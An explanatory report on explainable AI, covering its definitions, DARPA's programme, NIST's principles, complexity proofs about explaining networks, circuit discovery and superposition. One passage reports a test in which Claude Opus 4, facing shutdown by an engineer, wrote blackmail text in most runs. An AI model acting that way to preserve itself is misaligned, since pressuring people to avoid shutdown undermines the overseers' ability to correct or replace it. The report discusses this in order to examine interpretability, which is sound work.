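# Explainable AI: what it promises, why deep networks resist explanation, and how companies use the label

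## What "explainable AI" means and what it set out to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is both the aim of giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs and the research field that pursues that aim. It is distinct from the company xAI. Interest has grown because banks, hospitals and police forces now use systems that learn from data. Some of these systems predict well, but the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) notes that they are too complicated for even expert users to understand fully. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote this briefing for policymakers.

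A bank might use a computer model to decide whether to lend to a woman who has applied for a loan. It enters her income, debts and payment history, the model returns a refusal, and the bank passes it on to her. She wants to know why she was refused, and probably what she could do about it. The bank's risk department, or a regulator, wants to know whether the model is sound, meaning that it predicts defaults reasonably well, and on sensible grounds, for every sort of applicant. A researcher may have no interest in this loan or this bank, and may ask instead how the model turns the numbers it is given into the number it returns.

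An answer that helps one of these people can be useless to the others. "Your debts were too high" may satisfy the applicant, but it gives the regulator no information about the other forty thousand applications. A full printout of the model's arithmetic partly answers the researcher's question but is useless to the applicant. Much of the argument about XAI is about which of these questions an explanation should answer.

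### Models, deep networks and where explanations come from

A model here is a formula that turns data about a case into an output. Each item of data, such as income or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph, is an input variable. The simplest credit model is a scorecard. Suppose a steady job adds 3 points, an income above £30,000 adds 2, a missed payment in the past year subtracts 4, and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 3. An applicant with the job, the income and the missed payment scores 1 and is refused. Anyone can work out by hand that the missed payment caused the refusal, because the score would have been 5 without it.

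In traditional programming a person writes rules like these by hand. In machine learning the computer derives them from examples, which for a bank means past loans, each with a label that records whether the borrower repaid. Many of the systems that worry people are deep networks, models made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a setting of its own (a weight), adds up the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive and a zero if it is not:

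output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the unit's numerical inputs, and the w's and b are its settings. The first layer takes the input variables, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the answer, such as an estimated probability of default.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The computer runs a past loan through the network, compares the estimate with what the borrower really did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more loans for thousands or millions of rounds. Nobody chooses the final weights, and none of them has a label such as "missed payment". Even a toy network with 20 input variables and two layers of 100 units has about 12,000 weights.

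People call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell why it produced a given output. The cause can be complexity or secrecy. The Royal Society, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, notes that the term also covers proprietary models that users cannot access. By that standard, even the scorecard above is a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret.

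The bank can get an explanation in two ways. It can use an inherently interpretable model, such as the scorecard, which is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. Or it can keep the deep network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. Such a procedure might alter the applicant's data a little at a time, measure how the output changes, and score each input variable's contribution; researchers call these scores an attribution. Or it might search for a change that would have reversed the result ("with £4,000 less debt, the model would have approved you"), which is called a counterfactual explanation.

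With the scorecard, the explanation is the calculation itself. A post-hoc explanation is a separate description of the calculation, which can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. If the network based its decision on the applicant's postcode but the procedure outputs "high debts", she may well believe it, since she does have debts. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and no one could tell from its wording that it is wrong.

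### Two words without agreed meanings

Writers do not use the words "explainable" and "interpretable" consistently. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), reserved "interpretable" for models that people can follow as they stand, and used "explainable" for the practice of building a second model to account for a black box. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), argued that "interpretability" is not a single concept, and used the word for both the transparency of a model and explanations given after the fact.

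Official bodies have gone other ways. The Royal Society listed five terms (interpretable, explainable, transparent, justifiable, contestable) and conceded that people use them inconsistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, a federal measurement agency, defined its terms in the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI; the relevant chapter is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Among recent attempts to tidy up, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, adapted a set of definitions from earlier work on AI to software systems in general. Side by side, the definitions look like this:

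| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | several ideas under one word, including a transparent model and explanations after the fact | a part of interpretability |
| Rudin | people can follow the model itself | a second model accounts for a black box |
| Royal Society | some understanding of how the technology works | a wider range of users can understand why or how a conclusion came about |
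| NIST | why the system reached a decision, and what that means to the user | how the system reached a decision: its mechanisms |
| Leue and colleagues | the system can provide meaning in terms a human understands | the system can provide information that helps a human understand it |

The Royal Society and NIST nearly reverse the meanings of "interpretable" and "explainable". A bank that orders an "interpretable" system would get some insight into how the system works under the Royal Society's definition, but a reason that is meaningful to the user under NIST's. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

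The research literature of 2026 has not converged either. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors insist on the distinction while others ignore it, and attributes the differences more to the intuitions of separate disciplines than to any shared theory. Even within one medical specialty, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports inconsistent use of interpretability, explainability and transparency. It sets out seven terms of its own and credits Lipton, among others, for its distinction between the first two, though Lipton's own scheme, as the table indicates, does not separate them so cleanly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), which addresses people who write software specifications, describes the definition, requirements and metrics of explainability as all "overloaded".

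Swapping the two labels matters more because researchers don't agree on what an explanation is. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges the field to settle its foundations before inventing more methods, includes a survey of researchers. The 34 responses named 6 classes of explanation and 40 methods. Within attribution, 24 mentions were spread over 16 methods. The sample is small, and a field may reasonably use many methods, but *Position* adds that attribution has no formal gold-standard definition. Researchers therefore have no agreed standard for judging whether one of the 16 is better than another.

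*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the vagueness lets some defenders of XAI change their claims whenever a critic tests them. For example, if a critic shows that an explanation misreports the model, a defender could reply that it was only ever meant to help the user. The paper is hardly neutral, since it argues that the field should move on from XAI altogether. Its glossary also argues that if a post-hoc model were completely faithful to the original, with mechanisms and variables that clearly match, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no XAI.

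Leue and colleagues compared four published definitions of "explanation" and found that each defines it by its effect on the recipient, as information that makes something understandable or contributes to someone's understanding. None explicitly requires the information to be true of the system, so in the terms used above, these definitions lean towards plausibility. Leue and colleagues first propose a similar merged definition, in which an explanation is information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a context and for a goal. After working through their own list of requirements, they recommend adding correctness, which brings in faithfulness.

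These terms have no standard usage, so this report uses "XAI" to mean both the aim of giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs and the field that pursues that aim. "Interpretability research" means the study of how a model itself works, whether or not anyone affected receives a reason.

Researchers disagree about where mechanistic interpretability fits in this scheme. This branch of interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the internal computations of a trained network. Respondents to the *Position* survey counted it as one class of explanation, alongside attribution. Other researchers consider it separate, because its results go to people who build and study models, and a map of a network's features (the concepts or patterns it represents internally) would mean little to someone who was refused a loan. Both groups are describing the same work, which becomes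 XAI when someone turns a finding about the network into a reason that a person can use.

### From MYCIN to a training game

People wanted machines to explain their conclusions long before deep networks existed. MYCIN, a research system of the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and suggested treatments by applying a large set of rules that its developers had written by hand. Its developers, and those of similar systems, realised early on that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation, so they added a feature that showed which rules had led to each diagnosis. This took little extra work, because the program reached its conclusions by chaining those rules together, and a record of the chain was already a rough explanation.

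That history comes from *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which writers on the field often credit with the first use of the term "explainable AI". The paper is about *Full Spectrum Command*, a video game made as a training aid for the US Army, in which the player commanded a company of about 120 infantry soldiers in a mock town. The player gave orders to platoons, and the software broke them into smaller tasks. For "Clear the building", it assigned one squad to secure the perimeter and several more to assault the building, then divided the assault by floor, by room, and finally into positions for individual soldiers. Meanwhile, a second layer of software made soldiers take cover or return fire.

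By the end of this chain, a soldier's behaviour could look unconnected to the order that had caused it. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would conclude that their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own failures. To address this, they let the player replay the action after each mission, click on any soldier the software controlled, and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing. Ideally the answer would trace how the player's order, through the system's knowledge, led to the behaviour. These explanations were meant to help trainees learn from their mistakes, and they again drew on tasks and conditions that programmers had written down.

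Even with hand-written rules, the results disappointed. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, David Gunning, who ran the US Defense Department's later research programme on XAI, and David Aha concluded that the early explanation systems fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a program's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation. Opacity is therefore only part of the problem, since MYCIN's rules were open to inspection and users still needed more explanation.

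### What DARPA asked for

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, ran the programme that made XAI a large field. It issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The call attributed the difficulty of explaining AI partly to AI's success. Older systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, but they were too expensive to build and broke down in the complexity of the real world. Machine learning did better by building its own representations, but nobody could read them.

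DARPA wanted techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations, many of them false alarms, from an algorithm that sifts masses of data, and must decide which to pursue. Another was a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. Two weeks later, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) answered a bidder's question by describing the user as an expert in the subject matter but not in AI.

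In the bank, this person is the loan officer, not the applicant or the researcher. The officer sees the model's recommendation and has to decide whether to follow it. The programme did not count the people affected by a decision among its users, but later policy debates borrowed the vocabulary of XAI on their behalf.

The call sketched three strategies, without ruling out others:

- "Deep explanation" meant altering deep networks so that they learn representations that are easier to explain, or attaching human concepts to parts of a network. Some of this resembles what mechanistic interpretability later took up.
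- "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured models, such as short lists of rules, in place of opaque ones.
- "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model from the outside, as a black box, and inferring an approximate model that people could understand.

Under the last of these, the call suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. DARPA put the word in quotation marks itself, and presumably knew that in everyday speech a rationalisation is a respectable reason that somebody finds after the fact. So the call that launched the field already allowed for explanations valued primarily for their plausibility.

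DARPA's programme also paid more attention to the people receiving explanations than much of the later technical work did. The agency asked each development team to deliver a learning method and an interface for presenting its explanations, and it funded work on the psychology of explanation separately. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal this interest in how people understand things. The programme began in May 2017 with 11 development teams and a psychology team under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

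The teams worked on problems of their own choosing for the first 18 months and were to spend the next 30 on comparative tests using common problems. Under the evaluation plan, people would do the same task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with a conventional system that offered none. Gunning and Aha reasoned that an explanation's value depends on how much it helps a human user, which only an experiment with human users can measure.

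DARPA ranked the capabilities it wanted by difficulty. The most basic was explaining a single decision, a more advanced one was conveying the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model, and the most sophisticated was letting the user find and correct the model's mistakes. DARPA warned in its call that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning techniques of the day, and the later evaluation framework listed it as "extra credit". The programme ended in 2021, and *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews its successes and failures.

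### What a good explanation would have to be

As DARPA's programme drew to a close, NIST tried to define what an explainable system should provide to its users. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) starts with a deliberately minimal principle called Explanation. It requires only that a system supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, even if those reasons are wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. (This is wider than the definition in NIST's 2023 framework, which ties explainability to how a decision was made.) The other three principles add stricter requirements.

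The Meaningful principle requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. A developer and an applicant will therefore need different explanations, and the same person's needs will change as she gains experience. Explanation Accuracy, which is the same as faithfulness, requires that the explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Knowledge Limits requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program that receives a picture of an apple. It should report that it found no bird rather than name a species.

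They distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is right. Suppose the applicant would have defaulted, but the model refused her because of her postcode. The refusal was correct, but the letter blaming her debts is still false. A mistaken refusal can also come with an accurate explanation. By 2021, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

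Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that two of the principles conflict. A detailed explanation may describe the system well but lose its audience, and shortening it so that they can follow means leaving things out. Research on how people explain things to one another suggests that this will be hard to avoid. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they leave the alternative unstated. He also found that explanations are selective, because people do not want every cause and pick one or two that seem to matter.

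The right answer for the applicant depends on what she is comparing her refusal with. If she means "why refused and not approved?", the missed payment may be the answer. If she means "why me and not my brother, who missed one too?", the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in her income. DARPA's illustration of its goal had the user ask "Why not something else?" straight after "Why did you do that?". However, Phillips and colleagues cite research in which people understood a statement of why a system behaved as it did better than a statement of why it did not behave in some other way.

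The finding that explanations are selective is the bigger problem for anyone who wants them to be faithful. A network's output may depend on thousands of weights and every input variable at once, but a person wants only a couple of reasons. Someone, or some procedure, has to choose which reasons to give, and several choices may be defensible. An explanation can therefore mislead by what it omits, even if everything it says is true.

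### Five promises

DARPA, NIST and the Royal Society made claims for explainable AI, some firmly and some with reservations. Five of these claims are specific enough to test.

1. An explanation tells why the model decided as it did. DARPA wanted to give users an explanation of individual decisions, and Phillips and colleagues added the demand that it correctly reflect the system's reasons. This is a claim about the model, so the opinion of the person reading the explanation cannot settle it. One test is to change what the model relies on and see whether the explanation changes with it.

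2. It helps people find the model's errors. NIST states flatly that people can debug and monitor explainable systems more easily. The Royal Society has the example of a self-driving car, where engineers need to know why something malfunctioned even when the fault is minor. If the promise holds, people who get explanations should catch more faults than people who have only the model's outputs.

3. It helps people rely on the system when they should. Everything here hangs on DARPA's word "appropriately". Following a system's advice when it is wrong is overreliance, and an explanation that makes people more trusting across the board would produce more of it. The Royal Society warned that plausible-seeming explanations could mislead users about how well a system works. A fair test therefore has to include cases where the advice is bad. The abstract of the retrospective by Gunning and colleagues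 gives the programme's goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and the adverb has dropped out.

4. It lets people contest decisions. DARPA never asked for this. The nearest thing to a source is the Royal Society, which defines a contestable system as one whose users have the information they need to argue against a decision; NIST adds that transparency is often necessary for redress when an output is wrong. Both describe a condition that helps, and neither claims that an explanation is enough. The applicant would also need somebody at the bank with the power to change the result. What one would want to see is refused applicants using the reasons they receive to get wrong decisions overturned.

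5. It costs little accuracy. DARPA wanted more explainable models that would still perform at a high level, although the same call described an "inherent tension" between the two and remarked that the best-performing methods were often the least explainable. The Royal Society was more hopeful and thought that for some applications a system could be interpretable by design with no loss of accuracy. To check, one can train both kinds of model on the same data and count their mistakes on cases that neither has seen.

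## Why deep networks are hard to explain: the arguments and proofs

A system can be a black box because it is secret or because it is complex, but only the complexity comes from the network itself. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described a third kind of opacity, in which the people affected may lack the training to read code or statistics. She attributed the complexity to learning from data, which produces a calculation that fits the examples but has a great many variables and settings and doesn't follow the steps a person would use to reason.

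In principle, the bank could fix secrecy by publishing its scorecard, and the applicant could get around her lack of expertise by taking the scorecard to an expert. Neither step would help with complexity, because the engineers who built the bank's network can look at every weight in it and still be unable to tell her why it rejected her application.

### What the "black box myth" objection gets right

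Some critics think the AI industry profits from treating these kinds of opacity as the same. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) discusses a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The testers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer who planned to shut it down was cheating on his wife. In 84% of runs the model wrote text describing blackmail, and some press reports connected this with the mysterious workings of a black box. Salvaggio argues that the testers had written a story with only two possible endings, and that a model trained on language produced words to fit it.

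Much of what outsiders don't know about deep networks is simply unpublished. A company could release its training data, the standards it used to select that data, and the standing instructions it places ahead of a user's text. These are design decisions, and disclosing them requires no research breakthrough. Anyone with access to a network can also read every weight and follow every step of the arithmetic.

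But Salvaggio concedes that nobody knows how a network's connections combine to produce a particular output, so his confidence that the model was only matching statistical patterns when it produced the blackmail text goes further than the evidence he gives. Knowing how language models work in general doesn't settle whether he is right, just as knowing how training works doesn't tell the applicant why she was refused. We lack a short, true account of how all the network's steps led to the particular output, and the arguments below are about whether one exists and whether anyone could find it.

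### Variables that matter only in combination

A scorecard is easy to explain because each input variable adds or subtracts its own points, regardless of the other variables. Networks can also represent interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a network might have two switches as inputs, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and an output that should be 1 when exactly one switch is on.

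No scorecard can do this. Either switch alone would have to earn enough points to reach the pass mark, and the pass mark must be above zero, because no switches should mean no pass. Both switches together would then score at least twice the pass mark, when they ought to fail. A network with two units in its first layer manages it easily:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

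With one switch on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, and the output drops to 0.

The same task with n switches is called parity, where the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Networks can compute this too. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that one can efficiently turn any circuit of logic gates into a network of units like these.

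Now suppose there are 20 switches, 7 of them are on, and somebody asks why the output is 1. The positions of 19 switches don't determine the output, because the last one could still make the count odd or even. If each switch is as likely to be on as off, someone who knows 19 positions has the same 50% chance of guessing the output as someone who knows none. The shortest complete reason therefore has to list the positions of all 20 switches.

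This example shows something limited, because the model as a whole is simple to describe. Parity has a very short rule (count the switches that are on and see whether the number is odd), but a list of the inputs that settled one output can't be short. A counterfactual explanation is short but nearly useless, because flipping any one switch would have changed the result. That gives 20 equally good explanations and no reason to pick one.

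A real credit model is unlikely to behave like parity, and a few variables will often determine its decision. Parity is an extreme case, which proves only that a few variables are not guaranteed to be enough. But a network may respond to high debt only when income is low and the job is new, and then "your debts were too high" leaves out most of the reason. Researchers have to study a trained network to find out how much its inputs interact, and this is harder because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

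### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Suppose the bank stops trying to interpret its network and instead explains the network's decisions with a scorecard fitted to its outputs. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the scorecard matched the network for every applicant, the bank wouldn't need the network, so if it still does, the two must disagree for some applicants. A scorecard that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong about the network's decision for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of these.

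A second model can match the original's outputs without working the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In the data she has seen, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a second model could predict COMPAS's outputs quite well with a rule about race, even if COMPAS never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's outputs and concluded from it that COMPAS itself depended on race.

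Rudin's argument is strong against a substitute for the whole model, but it doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. "With £4,000 less debt, the model would have approved you" is a claim about one decision. The bank can check it by running the model again with the lower debt, and it can be true without reproducing the network. The argument also doesn't rule out a short, exact account of a large network, since a network trained on parity could have one. Rudin allows for this case, but says such a model was interpretable all along.

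Philosophers of science reply differently, arguing that useful scientific approximations are also wrong somewhere. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) compares post-hoc methods with idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subjects but still give people a high degree of understanding. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by falsely assuming that its particles don't interact.

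The comparison is good, but false assumptions can also do harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. The gas law works despite its false assumption because interactions between particles barely affect the result at low pressure and high temperature. They do matter at high pressure, where physicists use a different law.

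So the reply to Rudin holds when an explanation distorts only what made no difference to the decision. Sullivan derives tests from this condition. One checks whether the explanation model and the original give the same output for every input. Another, called elimination, removes the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. She cites a comparison of outputs in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement. She knew of no experiment that had tested elimination, though researchers had produced explanations that hid the most important variable. She concludes that LIME and SHAP, the leading attribution methods, fall short of the standard that the gas law meets.

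An approximate explanation also requires an audience that knows its limits. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down, but *SIDEs* points out that many people who receive explanations of AI know very little about machine learning. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which is more favorable to these methods, says their value depends on people staying aware of where and how an explanation departs from the model. It is reasonable to expect this of scientists, but a refusal letter that gives "high debts" as the reason, with no hint that this is an approximation, doesn't give its reader that awareness.

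Even philosophers sympathetic to post-hoc explanations have narrowed their claims. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends only a weak kind of understanding, in which a person grasps connections, perhaps just probabilistic ones, without necessarily having an actual explanation. That may be enough for a researcher looking for hypotheses, but not for an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her.

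### How hard it is to find a reason

Elimination tests whether the output ever changes when the supposedly irrelevant variables take any values. Barceló and colleagues studied how much computation this test and similar ones require for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

Their central notion is a sufficient reason: a set of the applicant's answers that settles the output whatever her other answers might have been. For a model M, an applicant x and a set S of input variables, S is a sufficient reason when

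M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S.

On the scorecard from the introduction (steady job +3, good income +2, missed payment −4, pass mark 3), the missed payment is a sufficient reason for refusal, because even with the job and the income the applicant reaches only 1. If she had the job, the income and no missed payment, she would score 5. The smallest sufficient reason for approval would then be the job together with the clean record, because those two reach the pass mark with or without a good income.

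With a linear model like this one, finding the smallest sufficient reason is quick. An algorithm can rank the variables by how strongly they favour the actual output, then take them from the top until the remaining ones could not reverse it. A network has no such ranking, because the effect of each variable may depend on all the others. If 100 yes-or-no variables are left open, there are about 10³⁰ possible applicants, and the reason is not sufficient if even one of them gets a different output.

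Complexity theory makes this precise. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A coNP-complete problem is the mirror image, where a counterexample is quick to check but ruling them all out may take very long. Problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still, and would stay hard even with a machine that solved every NP problem instantly. The #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are. Barceló and colleagues proved these results for linear models, decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) and networks:

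| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the output? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these variables settle the output? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | tractable | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | #P-complete | tractable | #P-complete |

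The table mostly supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models. Surprisingly, finding the shortest reason for a decision can be intractable even for decision trees, which people usually treat as easy to interpret. Anybody can follow the path through the flowchart that led to the decision, but some questions on that path may have made no difference. Linear models do worse than trees on counting, although the difficulty goes away when the points are small whole numbers, as they are on most scorecards. Which of the two is more interpretable therefore depends on what one wants to know.

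The second row is relevant to the reply to Rudin. If removing a variable means letting it take any value, then checking whether variables can be eliminated means checking whether the remaining ones are a sufficient reason. That problem is coNP-complete for networks, so it can be very hard to verify the condition that would make a simplified explanation acceptable.

### Finding circuits inside the network

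Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its units instead of its inputs. A circuit is a subset of the units, and it is sufficient if it reproduces the network's behaviour with all the other units switched off. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work for all inputs.

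Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. Adolfi and colleagues found that the hard versions of the problem remain hard under every kind of approximation they considered, including circuits a fixed number of units larger than the smallest one and methods that succeed only with high probability. They also showed that finding small sufficient reasons is already intractable for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Barceló and colleagues did find some evidence that shallower networks are easier to explain, at least when the question is the smallest change that reverses an output.

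They also found that a more modest problem, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour for a given input and contains at least one known unit whose removal would break it, though other units may be superfluous. One can find it quickly by switching off units one after another until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. The remaining circuit still reproduces the behaviour, and removing that last unit is known to break it.

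A popular algorithm for automated circuit discovery works roughly this way, removing components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains its mixed record. The circuits it finds are informative, but they may include units that do nothing and may fail on inputs the researchers did not test.

### What the proofs leave open

These are all worst-case results. If the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold, no method is quick for every network and every input, but the results don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Engineers solve large instances of many practical problems that are NP-complete in general. Adolfi and colleagues note that the single-input circuit problem can be translated into a standard logic puzzle for which good software exists.

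The definition of a sufficient reason is also very strict. The reason must hold for every combination of answers, including impossible ones, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A shorter reason might be enough for realistic applicants. Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case approach as a limitation of their framework and don't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of what a person can understand.

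Trained networks may well have some internal structure that makes them easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and often return circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour faithfully. These failures are suggestive, but they could also mean that the methods are poor. Measuring how hard real networks are to explain would do more to answer the question than another proof.

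### Several accounts of the same network

Suppose the search succeeds and somebody finds a small circuit that works. It may not be the only one. The two-switch task shows how this can happen, since there is another way to do it:

h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₄ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The earlier network counts the switches that are on and subtracts a correction when both are. This one has a unit for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first". Both networks give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which calculation a network uses.

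Looking inside a network doesn't necessarily settle how it reaches its answers. A single network can contain all four units, output half the sum of the two calculations, and treat any output above zero as "yes". It still answers correctly if h₃ and h₄ are switched off, or if h₁ and h₂ are switched off instead. The network therefore has two sufficient circuits that share no first-layer units, and each circuit needs both of its own. A method that looks for one small sufficient circuit could return either, so researchers could describe the same network in two quite different ways.

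Researchers can also disagree about what a given circuit does. The unit h₁ gives 0, 1 or 2, so one researcher could describe it as a counter and another as a detector for "at least one switch is on". Both descriptions fit everything the network does with two switches.

Researchers have more choices to make when they analyse large language models. Some find a circuit first and then try to interpret it, while others start with a guess about the algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. The second approach tends to miss algorithms that nobody thought of. The same behaviour can also yield several distinct circuits depending on how researchers do the analysis, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this lack of uniqueness perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. The paper notes that researchers must decide in advance what counts as the smallest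 part of a circuit, and that they usually assume each part performs a single operation.

Having several accounts isn't always a problem, because more than one can be true. If a bank approves anyone with a steady job or a guarantor, an applicant with both has two sufficient reasons for her approval. It becomes a problem when someone presents one account as the whole explanation. In the four-unit network, an engineer who found only the counting circuit might delete it to remove the behaviour, but the network would keep giving the same answers.

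## What researchers find when they look inside a network

Researchers usually call a network's units neurons, and they say that a neuron fires when its output is high. An obvious way to study a neuron is to run thousands of inputs through the network and see which ones make the neuron fire. If it fires only for pictures of dogs, it probably represents "dog". Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to use roughly this method to work through InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014.

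The method worked on some neurons in the early layers, which responded to simple patterns such as curves, but it worked much less well deeper in the network. One deeper neuron, 4e:55, fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several apparently unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes neurons like this as a roadblock for the whole project. An engineer who traces a calculation through 4e:55 can't tell whether the neuron passed on "cat" or "car". In the bank's network, the equivalent might be a unit that fires both for missed payments and for people who rent their homes.

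For several years, most researchers in the field believed that networks really do mix unrelated things in one neuron. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped persuade them, argued that they had instead misdescribed what the neuron responds to.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training networks small enough to examine completely.

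Suppose a layer has just two neurons, A and B. Its activity at any moment is a pair of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with A's output running across and B's running up. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own neuron, so that "cat" is the direction (1, 0) and "boat" is (0, 1). A later unit can then measure how much of a feature is present by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding up:

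reading = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, and v₁ and v₂ are the components of the feature's direction. The directions for "cat" and "boat" are perpendicular, so a cat adds nothing to the reading for "boat".

A sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a layer of n neurons has room for n. A network can fit in more features only if it accepts directions that are not quite perpendicular. Five features can share two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart:

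| Feature | Direction (A, B) | Reading when only a cat is present | Reading when a cat and bread are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| boat | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| bread | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| snow | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| violin | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The cat on its own produces small false readings for "boat" and "violin", which researchers call interference. Later units can remove these if each subtracts 0.35 from its reading and outputs zero when the result is negative, which leaves only "cat". But when a cat and bread appear together, their arrows add up to one that points towards "boat". After the subtraction, "boat" is the only reading left, and both correct readings are lost. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a dog and a heart together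 come out as an apple.

So the arrangement works well only if features rarely coincide. If each of the five appears in one input out of 100, two or more appear together in about one input in 1,000. If each appears in half of all inputs, that share rises to 81%. Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse. As this arithmetic suggests, the toy networks represented about as many features as they had neurons when the features were common, dropping the rest, and represented more when the features were sparse.

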